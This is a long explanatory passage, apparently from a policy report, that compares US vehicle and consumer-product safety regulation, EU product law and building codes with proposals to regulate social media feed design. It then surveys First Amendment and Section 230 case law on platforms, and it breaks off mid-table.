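In 1966 about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In 2025 the rate was 1.10, with 36,640 deaths, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). NHTSA estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025, in its November 2026 release *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

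Most of the improvement came before 2015, when the rate was already down to 1.15. The rate then rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, although cars had not become any less safe. Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) attributes the rise to emptier roads, less enforcement, and more speeding and impaired driving during the pandemic. The decline also began before the Act. The rate fell from above 20 in the early 1920s to about 5 by 1960, before any federal vehicle standards existed.

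Kahane tried to separate the effect of the cars from everything else. His method starts with the people who died and works backwards, but it is easier to follow forwards. Take 1,000 drivers who would die in frontal crashes with other vehicles in cars built to 1960 standards:

1. Steering columns that absorb energy cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879.
2. Three-point belts, if the drivers wear them, cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510.
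3. Airbags cut what is left by 25.3%, to 381.

Together the three save 619 of the 1,000 drivers. Kahane applied similar estimates to recorded fatal crashes, allowing for the type of crash, the seat, the equipment and whether the person wore a belt. He estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012.

For people inside cars and light trucks, the death rate per mile fell by 81% over those years. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology and a 57% reduction to everything else, including better roads and medicine, less drunk driving, and changes in who was driving. Together, these leave 44% of 43%, or about 19%, of the 1960 rate. Safer cars therefore account for roughly half of the improvement that advocates of the comparison cite.

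Regulation saved fewer lives than that, by an unknown amount. Kahane's total of 613,501 includes people saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, or that no standard ever required. For example, manufacturers generally improved door locks in the 1960s under industry standards that the government later adopted. Kahane also wrote for the agency whose standards he was assessing, although the data and the method are public.

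### Whether safer cars make drivers careless

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had saved no lives on balance. He reasoned that drivers who feel safer will drive faster or pay less attention, and that other people will bear some of the risk. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new devices. But when Peltzman used figures from the years before regulation to predict how many people would have died without it, he found that about as many had died with it. His data over time suggested that fewer occupants but more pedestrians were dying, and that non-fatal accidents had increased.

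Kahane's estimate can't settle this, because it doesn't account for crashes that belts might cause. If a belt made a driver reckless and then saved him in the resulting crash, the method would count a life saved but would not subtract the harm to any pedestrian he hit.

Later studies found some of the behaviour Peltzman described, but not enough to cancel the benefits. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used differences in belt use between states and over time, and reported in 2003 that higher use reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belt wearers endangered other people more. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied professional NASCAR racing, where they could observe the same drivers as cars became safer. The drivers took more risks, but not enough to offset the gain in safety.

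Kahane's figures also suggest that riskier driving did not cancel out the whole benefit of safer vehicles, at least for occupants. Between 1983 and 2012, the risk attributable to the vehicle fell by about half. If drivers had offset all of that by taking more risks, and nothing else had changed, his index for all other factors would have roughly doubled, but it fell from 51 to 43. Drivers could still have taken some extra risks, with better medicine and less drunk driving masking the effect. Peltzman's argument is still a good reason to measure how any safety rule affects people in practice, including those it was not meant to protect.

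### From standards to recalls

Congress created the agency to write standards, but by the mid-1980s it had largely turned to recalls. Mashaw and Harfst report that it lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology was feasible, but many rules were meant to push manufacturers into technology that hardly anyone used yet. Courts supported recalls, and the public liked them. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980.

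A recall fixes a part that fails, but does nothing about a car that works as designed and still protects people badly. Mashaw and Harfst cite studies suggesting that manufacturing defects cause no more than 1% of accidents, and see no solid evidence that the benefits of mass recalls come close to their costs. They acknowledge a dissenting estimate by the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez-Silva that recalling a car model reduces its accidents by about 10%.

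The agency began issuing standards again around the turn of the century, mostly under orders from Congress, but Mashaw and Harfst think these standards largely require what manufacturers already do. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was spreading before the agency made it compulsory. Such a rule can still help buyers of the cheapest cars, who might otherwise wait years for the feature. Mashaw and Harfst doubt the newer rules achieved much, and believe the agency's deference to the industry over airbags may have led to deaths.

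Cary Coglianese, a law professor who testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2013, says the data do not support the account of a slowdown in rules and a surge in recalls. Part of the disagreement is over what to count. A tally of rules counts a minor amendment the same as an airbag requirement, whereas Mashaw and Harfst care about whether a rule forced manufacturers to do something new.

### The people outside the car

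Of the 613,501 people saved in Kahane's estimate, only 2,935 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, who lived because better brakes or stability control kept a car from hitting them. Nearly everyone else was inside a car or light truck. Yet the 1966 Act is meant to protect "the public", and that definition is not limited to people who buy cars.

Saylor blames a habit of treating vehicle safety as consumer protection. At a Senate hearing in 2003, witnesses described two dangers of SUVs and pickups, each responsible for around 2,000 deaths a year. Tall vehicles could roll over, which mainly killed their own occupants. They also endangered people in smaller cars. In a head-on crash between a car and a pickup, people in the car were 6.2 times as likely to die as those in the pickup. Congress ordered rules to prevent rollovers, and NHTSA made stability control compulsory in 2007, but it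 accepted a voluntary agreement among manufacturers on the danger to other cars. In 2016 pickups were still 158% more likely than cars to kill the occupants of a car they hit.

Buyers had a reason to pay for protection against rollovers, so the market might have supplied some of it without a rule. But they had no such reason to pay to protect strangers, and some bought a large vehicle because it would fare better in a crash. Harm to other people is the externality that is supposed to justify common rules, yet the regulator largely left the industry to deal with it.

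Pedestrian deaths rose by more than half in the decade to 2019, to over 6,500. They peaked later and have since fallen. WLS 890 AM's *Pedestrian Deaths Fall for Third Straight Year* (2026) reports a 7% drop in 2025, but Kuntzman's *Pedestrian Fatalities Drop Again, But More Needs To Be Done* (2026) notes that the number was still 22.5% higher than in 2015. According to TRIP, deaths of all road users rose by only 3% over the same ten years.

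Saylor overstates the role of larger vehicles in calling the rise in pedestrian deaths their direct consequence. NHTSA researchers estimate that a pedestrian is up to three times as likely to die when hit by a light truck as by a car. But Saylor also cites an estimate by the economist Justin Tyndall that replacing all light trucks with cars would have prevented just over 8,000 pedestrian deaths since 2000. That is less than a tenth of the total, so most of the deaths must have had other causes, such as speed, lighting and road layout. Regulators could still have changed vehicle design. The EU has required tests of how car fronts strike pedestrians since 2005. NHTSA researchers identified the danger in the 1970s, but the agency repeatedly began work on rules and abandoned it. It proposed a head-protection test again in September 2024.

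### Conditions to hold platforms against

Car regulation worked best where most of these conditions held:

1. People agreed on what counted as harm and could count it. Few disputes arise over whether someone died in a crash, and a public census records the deaths; platforms have no equivalent.
2. Researchers understood how the injury happened well enough to trace it to a part, as with the rigid steering column and the driver's chest.
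3. The test was objective, so another laboratory could repeat it and get the same result. The first passive protection rule failed in court for lack of this.
4. The product on the road stayed the same as the one that passed the test. Volkswagen's software broke this condition.
5. The regulator could enter the factory, read the records and order a remedy, and injured people could still sue.
6. Rules for makers and rules for users supported each other. Belts saved far more people once states required drivers to wear them.
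7. The public put up with the measure. The interlock might have saved thousands of lives a year, but it lasted about one model year.
8. Officials checked afterwards whether a device worked and corrected it if necessary. Early airbags could kill children in the front seat, and the agency changed its requirements so that manufacturers could make them less forceful.
9. Somebody with power over the rules looked after people who were not customers. American vehicle standards mostly failed on this point, and rules that protect only a platform's own users would fail in the same way.

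## How product standards and building codes are written and enforced

Congress created a separate regulator for cars, but most household goods share one. A law that covers cribs, lawn mowers and cigarette lighters can't describe how to build each of them. In the United States, industry committees write most of the detailed standards. In Europe, standards bodies write them to meet goals that legislators set. Private experts draft building codes, which become law only when a city or state adopts them.

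### Household goods in the United States

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) through the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), after finding that many products had become too complex for buyers to foresee the dangers. The commission's task is to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury". It oversees about 10,000 types of product and had about 560 employees in 2017.

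The word "unreasonable" leaves room for some risk. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 legal analysis, *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, gives the example of a hammer, which can break a finger but isn't defective for that reason. Companies and the agency have to consider how useful a product is, how badly it could hurt someone, who the likely victims are, and whether the danger is obvious. Before CPSC can impose a mandatory standard, it must find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome rule would reduce the risk adequately.

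Since 1981 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has generally had to rely on voluntary standards, unless they would leave too much of the risk in place or too few companies would follow them. Committees of manufacturers, researchers and consumer advocates write these standards at organisations such as ASTM International, and often need several years to agree. CPSC issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the Consumer Product Safety Act between 1972 and 2018, most of them before 1981. It can't enforce a voluntary standard directly, and GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2012 that nobody routinely tracked compliance. Many companies comply anyway, because retailers ask for proof and because ignoring a standard could hurt them in a product liability lawsuit.

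Most enforcement comes after a product goes on sale. A company that learns its product may pose a substantial hazard must tell CPSC immediately. Its staff also look for dangers using reports from a sample of hospital emergency departments. They grade the hazard by how likely it is to kill or injure people, then negotiate a repair, replacement or refund with the company. If the company refuses, CPSC must usually hold a hearing before it can order a recall, and the company can then go to court, so the agency seldom tries to order one.

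For platforms, the duty to report might matter more than any single standard. A crib maker usually learns of a danger when parents complain, but a platform company can run an experiment on millions of users to learn what a feature does to them, and outsiders rarely see the results.

### The small-parts test for toys

The rule on small parts in toys shows the American system working well. The final version, *16 CFR 1501.1* (1979), covers toys for children under three. Testers place the toy in a cylinder 1¼ inches wide and up to 2¼ inches deep, about the size of a small child's fully expanded throat. If the toy fits entirely inside in any position, without being squeezed, nobody may sell it for that age group. The same ban applies if a piece that breaks off during rough handling tests fits inside. Today the manufacturer or importer must certify that the toy passes, generally after an accredited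 outside laboratory has tested it.

When the CPSC announced its plan in *Rules To Reduce Childhood Chokings Proposed*, it expected only a small portion of products to need a redesign. The main trade association already had a similar voluntary standard, and its members made about 90% of domestically sold toys by value, so the law mainly had to bring in companies outside the association.

Even this simple test involves a judgement about value. CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling* lists exemptions for balloons, crayons and the buttons on children's clothes. These can also choke a child, but the agency thought them useful or educational enough to allow. Balloons must carry a warning instead.

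Howell argues that toy rules work because a loose part endangers all young children in roughly the same way. A post about food may harm only a reader with an eating disorder, and the company can't know beforehand which reader that is. Howell therefore wants users and companies to share responsibility. The difference between readers is a good objection to any test of single posts, but a weaker one to a test of a feature's effect on thousands of people, because regulators already compare groups this way for medicines, which also affect patients differently.

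### Product law in Europe

Until the mid-1980s, European legislators wrote detailed technical specifications into the law itself, and had to amend whole laws when technology moved on. Orgalim's *FAQs Support document for the NLF*, a guide from an industry association, describes how they then split the work. It now runs roughly like this:

1. Legislators state essential requirements, which say what a product must achieve for safety.
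2. The European Commission asks standards bodies to write the technical detail, and lists the standards it accepts in the EU's Official Journal.
3. The manufacturer assesses the product and documents the result. For some riskier products, an independent body must check it too.
4. National authorities inspect goods on the market and order companies to withdraw unsafe ones.

A manufacturer doesn't have to follow a listed standard, but one that does gets a "presumption of conformity" for the risks the standard covers, as a presentation from the Portuguese business confederation CCP (2025) explains. A manufacturer that chooses another method has to show that it is safe. Most companies therefore have good reason to follow the standard, which gives whoever writes it a great deal of power.

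The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to consumer goods that no specialised law covers (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). It defines a product as safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only minimal risks that are acceptable and compatible with that use. Manufacturers must analyse the risks before sale and keep their technical documents for ten years, according to the testing company Intertek (2023). They must also report dangerous products and accidents through an online gateway, and consumers can complain through a public portal (EU-OSHA, *Regulation 2023/988/EU*).

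The system depends on more than 3,600 standards, according to a European Commission proposal (Europaudvalget, 2025). Standards bodies usually sell these documents, even though the standards have legal effects. *Uncertainty in Standardisation*, a brief from Sweden's trade board (Kommerskollegium), warns that a court ruling on public access to standards has put the whole model at risk. Rules for feeds would make this problem worse, because parents and journalists would want to read them as well as engineers.

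The EU AI Act divides the work in the same way, but neither of the general product safety laws plainly covers a platform's feed. The American Act applies to "any article" and the EU Regulation to "any item", including items that come with a service. Legislators who want to regulate platforms this way would probably have to pass a new law, as the Commission proposes with the KIDS Act.

### Buildings and medicines

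In the United States, private organizations write model building codes. The International Code Council publishes the most widely used one, and the National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code. Both normally issue new editions every three years. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, often with changes, so neighbouring cities may enforce different editions.

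Anyone who wants to build submits plans, and an official checks them against the code before issuing a permit. Changing a staircase in the plans costs far less than rebuilding it, so this review catches mistakes while they are cheap to fix. Inspectors then visit at fixed stages, such as before the builders close the walls over the wiring. Nobody may move in until the building has passed inspection.

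Medicines face a harder test than building plans, which a plan checker compares with known rules. A drug company must show through trials in people that its product is safe and works. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug about ten months after accepting it for review. Patients have to wait for the trials and the review, even when the drug turns out to work.

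A new feed may be more like a drug than a building, although supporters of prior approval for feeds often cite building codes. An official can count the exits on a floor plan, but nobody can tell from a ranking system's design how it will affect teenagers' sleep, so approval would require a trial. Platforms already run A/B tests and could run such trials cheaply. But a two-week test of viewing time won't reveal harm that takes two years to build up.

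### Prescriptive and performance standards

A prescriptive standard names the part or feature that a product must or must not have, while a performance standard sets only the result.

| | Prescriptive standard | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap to check, but everyone must use the same solution even if a cheaper one exists | Makers can look for the cheapest solution, but must pay for design and testing |
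| Evasion | Fit the feature in a way that defeats its purpose | Tune the product to the test |
| Updating | Each new solution needs an amendment | New solutions need no amendment, but new dangers may |

Since 2010, the American table saw industry's voluntary standard has required a modular guard around the blade. An inspector can see at once whether a saw has the guard, but users can take it off if it gets in their way. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) found no sign that injuries fell between 2010 and 2021, although more and more saws had the guard. In 2017, about 26,500 people went to emergency departments after touching a blade, and about 2,800 of them lost a finger or another body part.

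CPSC therefore proposed a performance standard. When a probe that stands in for a finger approaches the spinning blade at one metre per second, the saw may cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. The agency expected the rule to prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the limit. At least one company had a system that detects a hand before it touches the blade and pulls the blade below the table within milliseconds.

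The cost would have fallen most heavily on companies that sell few saws. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC seeks comments on its proposed safety standard addressing blade contact injuries* (2023), a notice from the federal office that speaks for small businesses, gives the CPSC's estimate of $100,000 to $700,000 to redesign each model. If a redesign cost $500,000, a company that sold 100,000 saws of that model would pay $5 per saw. A company that sold 1,000 would pay $500 per saw, which is more than the $129 price of the cheapest saws on the market.

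People associated with SawStop, a company that made such a safety system, asked for the rule in 2003. Commissioner Peter Feldman voted against the proposal because the petitioner held more than 100 patents on the technology, and he warned of a monopoly in his statement in the CPSC minutes. A 2017 trade ruling had already kept Bosch's rival saw out of the country for infringing two of those patents. In *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, the Power Tool Institute, a manufacturers' group, adds that some patents appear to cover any device that reaches a given level of performance. If that is right, manufacturers had much less freedom than the rule seemed to give them.

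The agency withdrew the proposal in September 2025, 22 years after the petition. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) gives cost, consumer choice and competition as reasons for dropping this and several other rules. The National Consumers League still wants the standard and puts the cost of these injuries at more than $4 billion a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. By its own estimate, the government gave up large benefits. The patents were a real problem, but the government could have dealt with them by making licences on fair terms a condition of the rule.

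Performance standards can also miss new products. Water beads are tiny when dry and swell in liquid, so a bead that a child swallows can grow inside the body. The small-parts cylinder measures a toy at one size, and the small-parts ban covers only toys for children under three. CPSC therefore added a separate test, under which beads that expand must pass whole through a gauge (Intertek, *US CPSC published new mandatory requirements for water beads and neck floats*, 2025).

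A prescriptive rule for a feed might require a stopping point after a certain number of posts, but a company could comply with a pause that users dismiss in half a second. A performance rule might instead limit how many minors are still scrolling at two in the morning. That limit would be harder to get around with a token feature, but the company would need to know which users are minors, and a small firm might struggle to pay for the measurement. Prescriptive rules make sense for simple features that officials can check by opening the app, while performance rules need a trusted test first.

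### Who would write rules for platforms

An elected legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is badly placed to set details such as how many seconds a pause should last. A law that names today's features may be out of date before it takes effect, the same problem that led Europe to change its system in the 1980s.

A standards body could revise the details more easily, but the companies it regulates may end up writing them. When the CPSC adopted a mandatory rule for infant sleep products, Consumer Reports (2021) and other consumer groups defended it in court. They argued that the earlier voluntary standard for inclined sleepers had protected company interests and conflicted with medical guidelines. This risk is greater for platforms, because the largest companies employ most of the engineers who understand these systems and hold most of the data. These companies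 might also favour tests that smaller ones can't afford.

Industry influence doesn't always produce a bad standard, as the toy case shows. That standard may have turned out well because anyone could check a toy with a cheap cylinder, so a weak test would have been easy to expose. Public data would let outsiders check a platform standard in a similar way. The law can also let a public authority replace a standard that fails, as CPSC did for infant sleep. Drafting committees could reserve seats for researchers and user groups and pay them for their time, since companies will pay their own staff to take part.

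A citizens' panel would let randomly chosen members of the public question experts and make recommendations. The panel couldn't design a test for a ranking system, but it could say how much convenience people should give up to protect those who overuse a feature, which engineers have no special authority to decide. In 2022, Meta held this type of consultation on bullying in virtual reality with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries, but the results didn't bind the company. A panel would have more influence if the law required an agency to respond publicly to its recommendations.

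### A building code for platforms

David Broniatowski and Joseph Simons, engineers at George Washington University, want experts to draft a code for large platforms and AI systems, and each jurisdiction to decide whether to make it compulsory. In *A Building Code for Digital Infrastructures* (2026), republished by the research institute TRAILS, they compare today's platforms to casinos. A casino has no windows, so gamblers lose track of time, and its floor plan leads them past the tables wherever they go. In this comparison, banning children from platforms is like banning them from the casino, which still leaves them without a community centre.

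They look to architecture because their own research found problems with removing content and accounts. When Facebook removed vaccine misinformation, motivated users found new routes to similar material, which was often more misleading and polarised than before. On Twitter, removing accounts did not stop clusters of vaccine sceptics from becoming more viral.

Broniatowski and Simons propose that platforms publish "blueprints" explaining how design choices, such as how people join groups and what different types of user may do, are likely to affect behaviour. Recorders modelled on an aircraft's black box would collect standard data about the network, including how many alternative routes information can take between users. Independent inspectors would use the data to check the platform continuously. Platforms would also have to show that they can manage the flow of any viral post, regardless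 of its content. Broniatowski and Simons contrast this with audits under current EU law, which they fear will mostly check, after the damage is done, whether a company followed its own rules.

The Facebook and Twitter findings show that removal can fail, but not which architecture would work better. Fire codes grew out of fires whose causes investigators could trace, such as a locked exit, and nobody has a comparable list of causes for platforms. The proposal doesn't specify how fast a post may spread or how much exposure is harmful. For now its most useful part is probably the recorder, which would give engineers the evidence to write such limits. According to the proposal, researchers once had similar access through CrowdTangle and Twitter's academic data service, both now closed, so the technical obstacles are small.

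Broniatowski and Simons expect compliance with the code to protect companies from liability, but federal law offers no such protection for household goods or cars. Immunity would give companies a strong reason both to adopt the code and to keep it weak.

### A dedicated agency

Two Senate bills would have created federal commissions to regulate digital platforms, but neither passed. Senator Michael Bennet introduced the first, for a Federal Digital Platform Commission, in 2022 and again in 2023. A council of technologists and public interest experts would have proposed technical standards and codes of conduct, which the commission could adopt. The commission that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed in 2023 could have licensed the largest platforms and revoked licences for serious, repeated misconduct.

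The Social Media NUDGE Act, which also failed, was more cautious. Government agencies would have studied the health effects of social media, identified measures that work regardless of what users post, and worked out how to make platforms adopt them. Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part III* suggests that the debate might have better evidence today if Congress had passed the bill. The group, which campaigns for an open internet, supports a dedicated digital regulator but opposes direct regulation of algorithmic amplification, so it would probably resist the limits on viral posts that Broniatowski and Simons have in mind.

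Any government that wants to influence what people read would be tempted to use an agency with power over feeds. The United States usually guarded against this kind of interference by making agencies independent. Congress gave CPSC's five members seven-year terms, barred them from owning substantial stock in manufacturers, and let the president remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) lists CPSC among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of three CPSC members that September, and a judge closed their case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by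 judge* (2026). One of the three, Richard Trumka, told CBS News that more than a dozen safety rules had stalled since they left.

A new platform commission would probably be just as exposed. The president could replace its members shortly before an election, and the new members could investigate a hostile platform while ignoring a friendly one. Vague laws make such selective enforcement easier. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation, complains that Congress never defined "product defect" and so left the CPSC wide discretion. Such discretion can lead to an expensive recall for a toy company. A platform company might remove posts that annoy the government to avoid a similar expense.

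Congress could reduce the danger by requiring objective tests, as it did for cars, and by letting courts review each decision. Public Knowledge suggests treating a claim or proposal as a matter of content if it depends on particular pieces or types of content. A separate body could write the standards, so that the officials who enforce them couldn't tailor them to one company. But officials can still enforce a neutral rule selectively. Publishing inspection results for every large platform would at least make this visible.

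### Keeping up with weekly changes

A building changes little after inspection, but a platform may change every week, and an A/B test can give two users different versions on the same day. If regulators had to approve every change, companies would have to wait to fix bugs, and small companies would suffer most because they couldn't afford a compliance department. If regulators approved a platform only once, the approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use.

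Building law offers a partial model for deciding which platform changes need review. An owner can repaint a room without a permit but needs one to remove a load-bearing wall. Platform law could likewise let companies make routine changes without review but require a new one when they alter what the ranking system maximises or introduce a new way for strangers to contact children. Smaller platforms could face lighter duties, though a size threshold would have to account for small services that are popular mainly with children.

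Major changes can be hard to tell from routine ones. Engineers know which walls hold up a roof, but on a platform, a small change to a notification might affect use more than a new menu. Companies would also have an incentive to describe major changes as routine. An agency could let companies classify their own changes but require them to keep a record of every version and its test results. It could then check a sample, much as American officials test cars that manufacturers have certified themselves.

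## Where design ends and content begins

An inspector can test a toy for loose parts without forming an opinion of the toy. Feeds are harder to regulate because they consist of things people say to one another, so a rule about how a feed works can become a rule about what people get to hear. Supporters of design rules promise to avoid this. Some of their proposals do, but others require someone to judge what posts say, and an American court may block a law for that reason.

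### Six rules, from clearest to hardest

A rule is more likely to concern design than content if an inspector could check compliance without reading any posts, and if the harm it is meant to prevent could occur even if every post were harmless.

| Rule | Can an inspector check it without reading posts? | Could harmless posts cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on notifications | Yes, by counting them | Yes, any alert can wake someone |
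| No autoplay | Yes, by opening the app | Yes, people can lose sleep over pleasant videos |
| Feed without profiling | Yes, by examining which data the software uses | Partly |
| Limits on resharing | Yes, by counting shares | Rarely |
| Ban on ranking for engagement | Partly, depending on what replaces it | Partly |
| Duty to reduce repeated exposure to sad videos | No | No, the subject matters |

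A cap on notifications is plainly about design, because a message at three in the morning wakes a teenager whether it is kind or cruel. A ban on autoplay is almost as clearly about design, although autoplay only works if the next video is worth watching.

A feed without profiling doesn't use people's past behaviour or personal details to choose their posts. Inspectors would need access to the company's software, but they could check what data it uses without looking at the posts it selects. Some of the harm from profiled feeds also depends on the content. A profiled feed of cooking videos may keep someone up late, but when a teenager gets one extreme diet video after another, the videos themselves do part of the damage.

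A limit on resharing might let users forward a post to only five chats at a time. Software can apply this limit without checking what a post says, so it affects recipes and rumours alike. But its supporters usually want it because of the content people share, such as rumours.

If a government bans ranking for engagement, companies have to rank by something else. They could put the newest posts first without judging them, but to rank by quality, somebody would have to define quality. "Engagement" is also hard to define. A company could ask users whether posts were worth their time and rank posts by the answers it predicts, and lawyers could argue over whether those answers count as engagement.

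A duty to reduce repeated exposure to sad videos can't work until somebody decides which videos are sad. The European Commission's concern about "rabbit holes" on TikTok raises the same difficulty. A limit on long runs of similar videos, whatever their subject, would be closer to neutral, and software could estimate how similar videos are by checking whether the same users watch them. But the limit would also interrupt harmless viewing, such as a teenager learning chess from videos.

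### How American courts sort speech rules

The First Amendment stops American governments from abridging freedom of speech, and it protects companies as well as individuals. A court reviewing a law asks roughly these questions:

1. Does the law restrict expression at all? If not, the First Amendment doesn't stand in its way.
2. Does it single out speech for its subject or message? Such a law is content-based and gets strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws survive.
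3. Does it restrict speech regardless of the message? Such a law is content-neutral and gets intermediate scrutiny. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

In 1989 the Supreme Court let New York City make performers at a Central Park bandshell use the city's sound system and technician, which kept the volume down. The rule was content-neutral because it applied to every kind of music. But courts treat even a neutrally worded law as content-based if the government can justify it only by pointing to what people say. They could treat a resharing limit that way if its sponsors spent the debate complaining about one party's rumours.

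Courts have had to decide whether several features regulated by California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976) are design or content. The law requires a parent's consent before a platform can give a minor a feed that selects posts using information about the minor. Minors can still search for posts and follow creators without that consent. The law's default settings, which only a parent could change, hid like counts, made accounts private, and stopped notifications at night and during school hours. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued to block the law.

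The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on several of these provisions in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* in September 2025. Nelson (2025) wrote for the three judges that the rule on like counts was content-based. A platform could show a minor a post, and presumably mention that other people had reacted to it, but it couldn't give the number. The restriction therefore depended on what the platform said about the post. The rule failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families instead.

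The private account default survived. It limits who can see a minor's posts, whatever the posts say, so it had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The judges accepted that minors who can't seek the approval of a worldwide audience may spend less time on the app.

The notification limit comes closest to regulating design alone, but it is not in force. District Judge Edward Davila blocked it in December 2024, partly because it applied only to services with personalised feeds, leaving other apps free to send similar alerts at the same hours. Nelson notes that California didn't appeal that part of the decision. A rule can apply regardless of what is in the posts and still be blocked because it covers too few companies.

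Exemptions also create a risk. SB 976 exempts sites where users only buy, sell or review products, and NetChoice argued that this made the whole law content-based. The Ninth Circuit disagreed but called it a close question. The safest course for a legislature is probably to regulate the timing, quantity and audience of posts, with few exemptions, and to be wary of dictating what information a platform may display.

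### Section 230 and the speed filter

Platforms also have a defence under Section 230, a federal provision from 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and it protects the service's decisions to remove posts. If someone posts a lie about a dentist, the dentist can sue that person but generally not the platform. Section 230 also overrides state laws that conflict with it.

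*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the clearest case in which a design claim overcame this defence. Snapchat had a filter that let users display their current speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at more than 110 miles per hour and hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before. Their parents said many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100. They argued that Snap knew of earlier crashes and had designed the filter negligently.

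A district court dismissed the lawsuit under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product. Snap had built the filter itself and could have removed or changed it without monitoring any user's messages. The claim would have been the same even if nobody had posted the photo. The judges did not decide whether Snap had been negligent.

Most features are harder to separate from posts than a speedometer is. Bambauer reports that in the lawsuits by school districts and states against Meta, a court dismissed claims about how the company timed and clustered notifications of other users' posts, and about algorithms that promote addictive engagement. An inspector can count notifications without reading them, but each one also announces something another person posted, so a court may treat a claim about notifications as a claim about publishing.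 Bambauer adds that some other design claims have gone ahead.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) opened another way around Section 230. TikTok's "For You" feed showed a 10-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. According to *KOSA's Path Forward* (Burke, Lee and King, 2024), most of the judges on a Third Circuit panel held that the feed was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. The ruling departed from the prevailing view among courts that recommendations are part of publishing other people's posts.

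*Anderson* gives much weaker support for design rules than *Lemmon*. The speed filter in *Lemmon* was dangerous whatever anyone posted, but the girl in *Anderson* died after seeing a particular video. To prevent more cases like hers, a platform would need to moderate content by finding such videos and keeping them out of children's feeds.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in the lawsuits over social media addiction because it lacked jurisdiction at that stage, so it did not decide how far Section 230 reaches in those cases. It held that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,400 lawsuits could therefore continue. A trial can be costly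 for a company even if it wins.

In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. Section 230 was still in force in November 2026, when Meta relied on it in a new lawsuit. Repeal would expose platforms to far more claims about both posts and features, but it wouldn't remove the First Amendment objections to design rules.

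### Whether a feed is speech

The Supreme Court came close to answering where design ends and content begins in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it compiles and organises other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. A government may not override those choices to achieve a balance of views it prefers.

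The majority left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave, without regard to content standards. In its 2025 ruling on SB 976, the Ninth Circuit put feeds on a spectrum, from software that promotes the platform's own message to software that gives people whatever they seem to want and is probably not expressive. The judges refused to place every feed at once, so NetChoice couldn't get the feed rule blocked for the whole industry. Meta, TikTok and Google then each sued separately.

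Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect all its feeds. Davila (2026) rejected the companies' arguments in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in August, and let California enforce the feed rule for the time being. The companies say they want to tell each user "we think you will find this interesting", but the user's data determines what "this" is. Davila used a comparison from California's lawyers, describing the resulting feed as a mirror that reflects people's apparent interests back to them. A company that shows someone cat videos is responding to that person's apparent interests, not expressing its managers' opinion of cats.

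In Davila's view, moderation differs from personalisation because people at the company decide that nudity or hate speech is unacceptable and write rules against it. He found that the two can be separated, despite the companies' argument to the contrary, because the systems first remove or demote posts that break the rules and then rank what is left for each user. SB 976 affects only the ranking.

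To rank posts, Meta's software estimates the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines these estimates into one score. With invented weights, for example, the score might be the chance of a like, plus 2 times the chance of a comment, plus 3 times the chance of finishing the video.

| | Like | Comment | Finish | Score |
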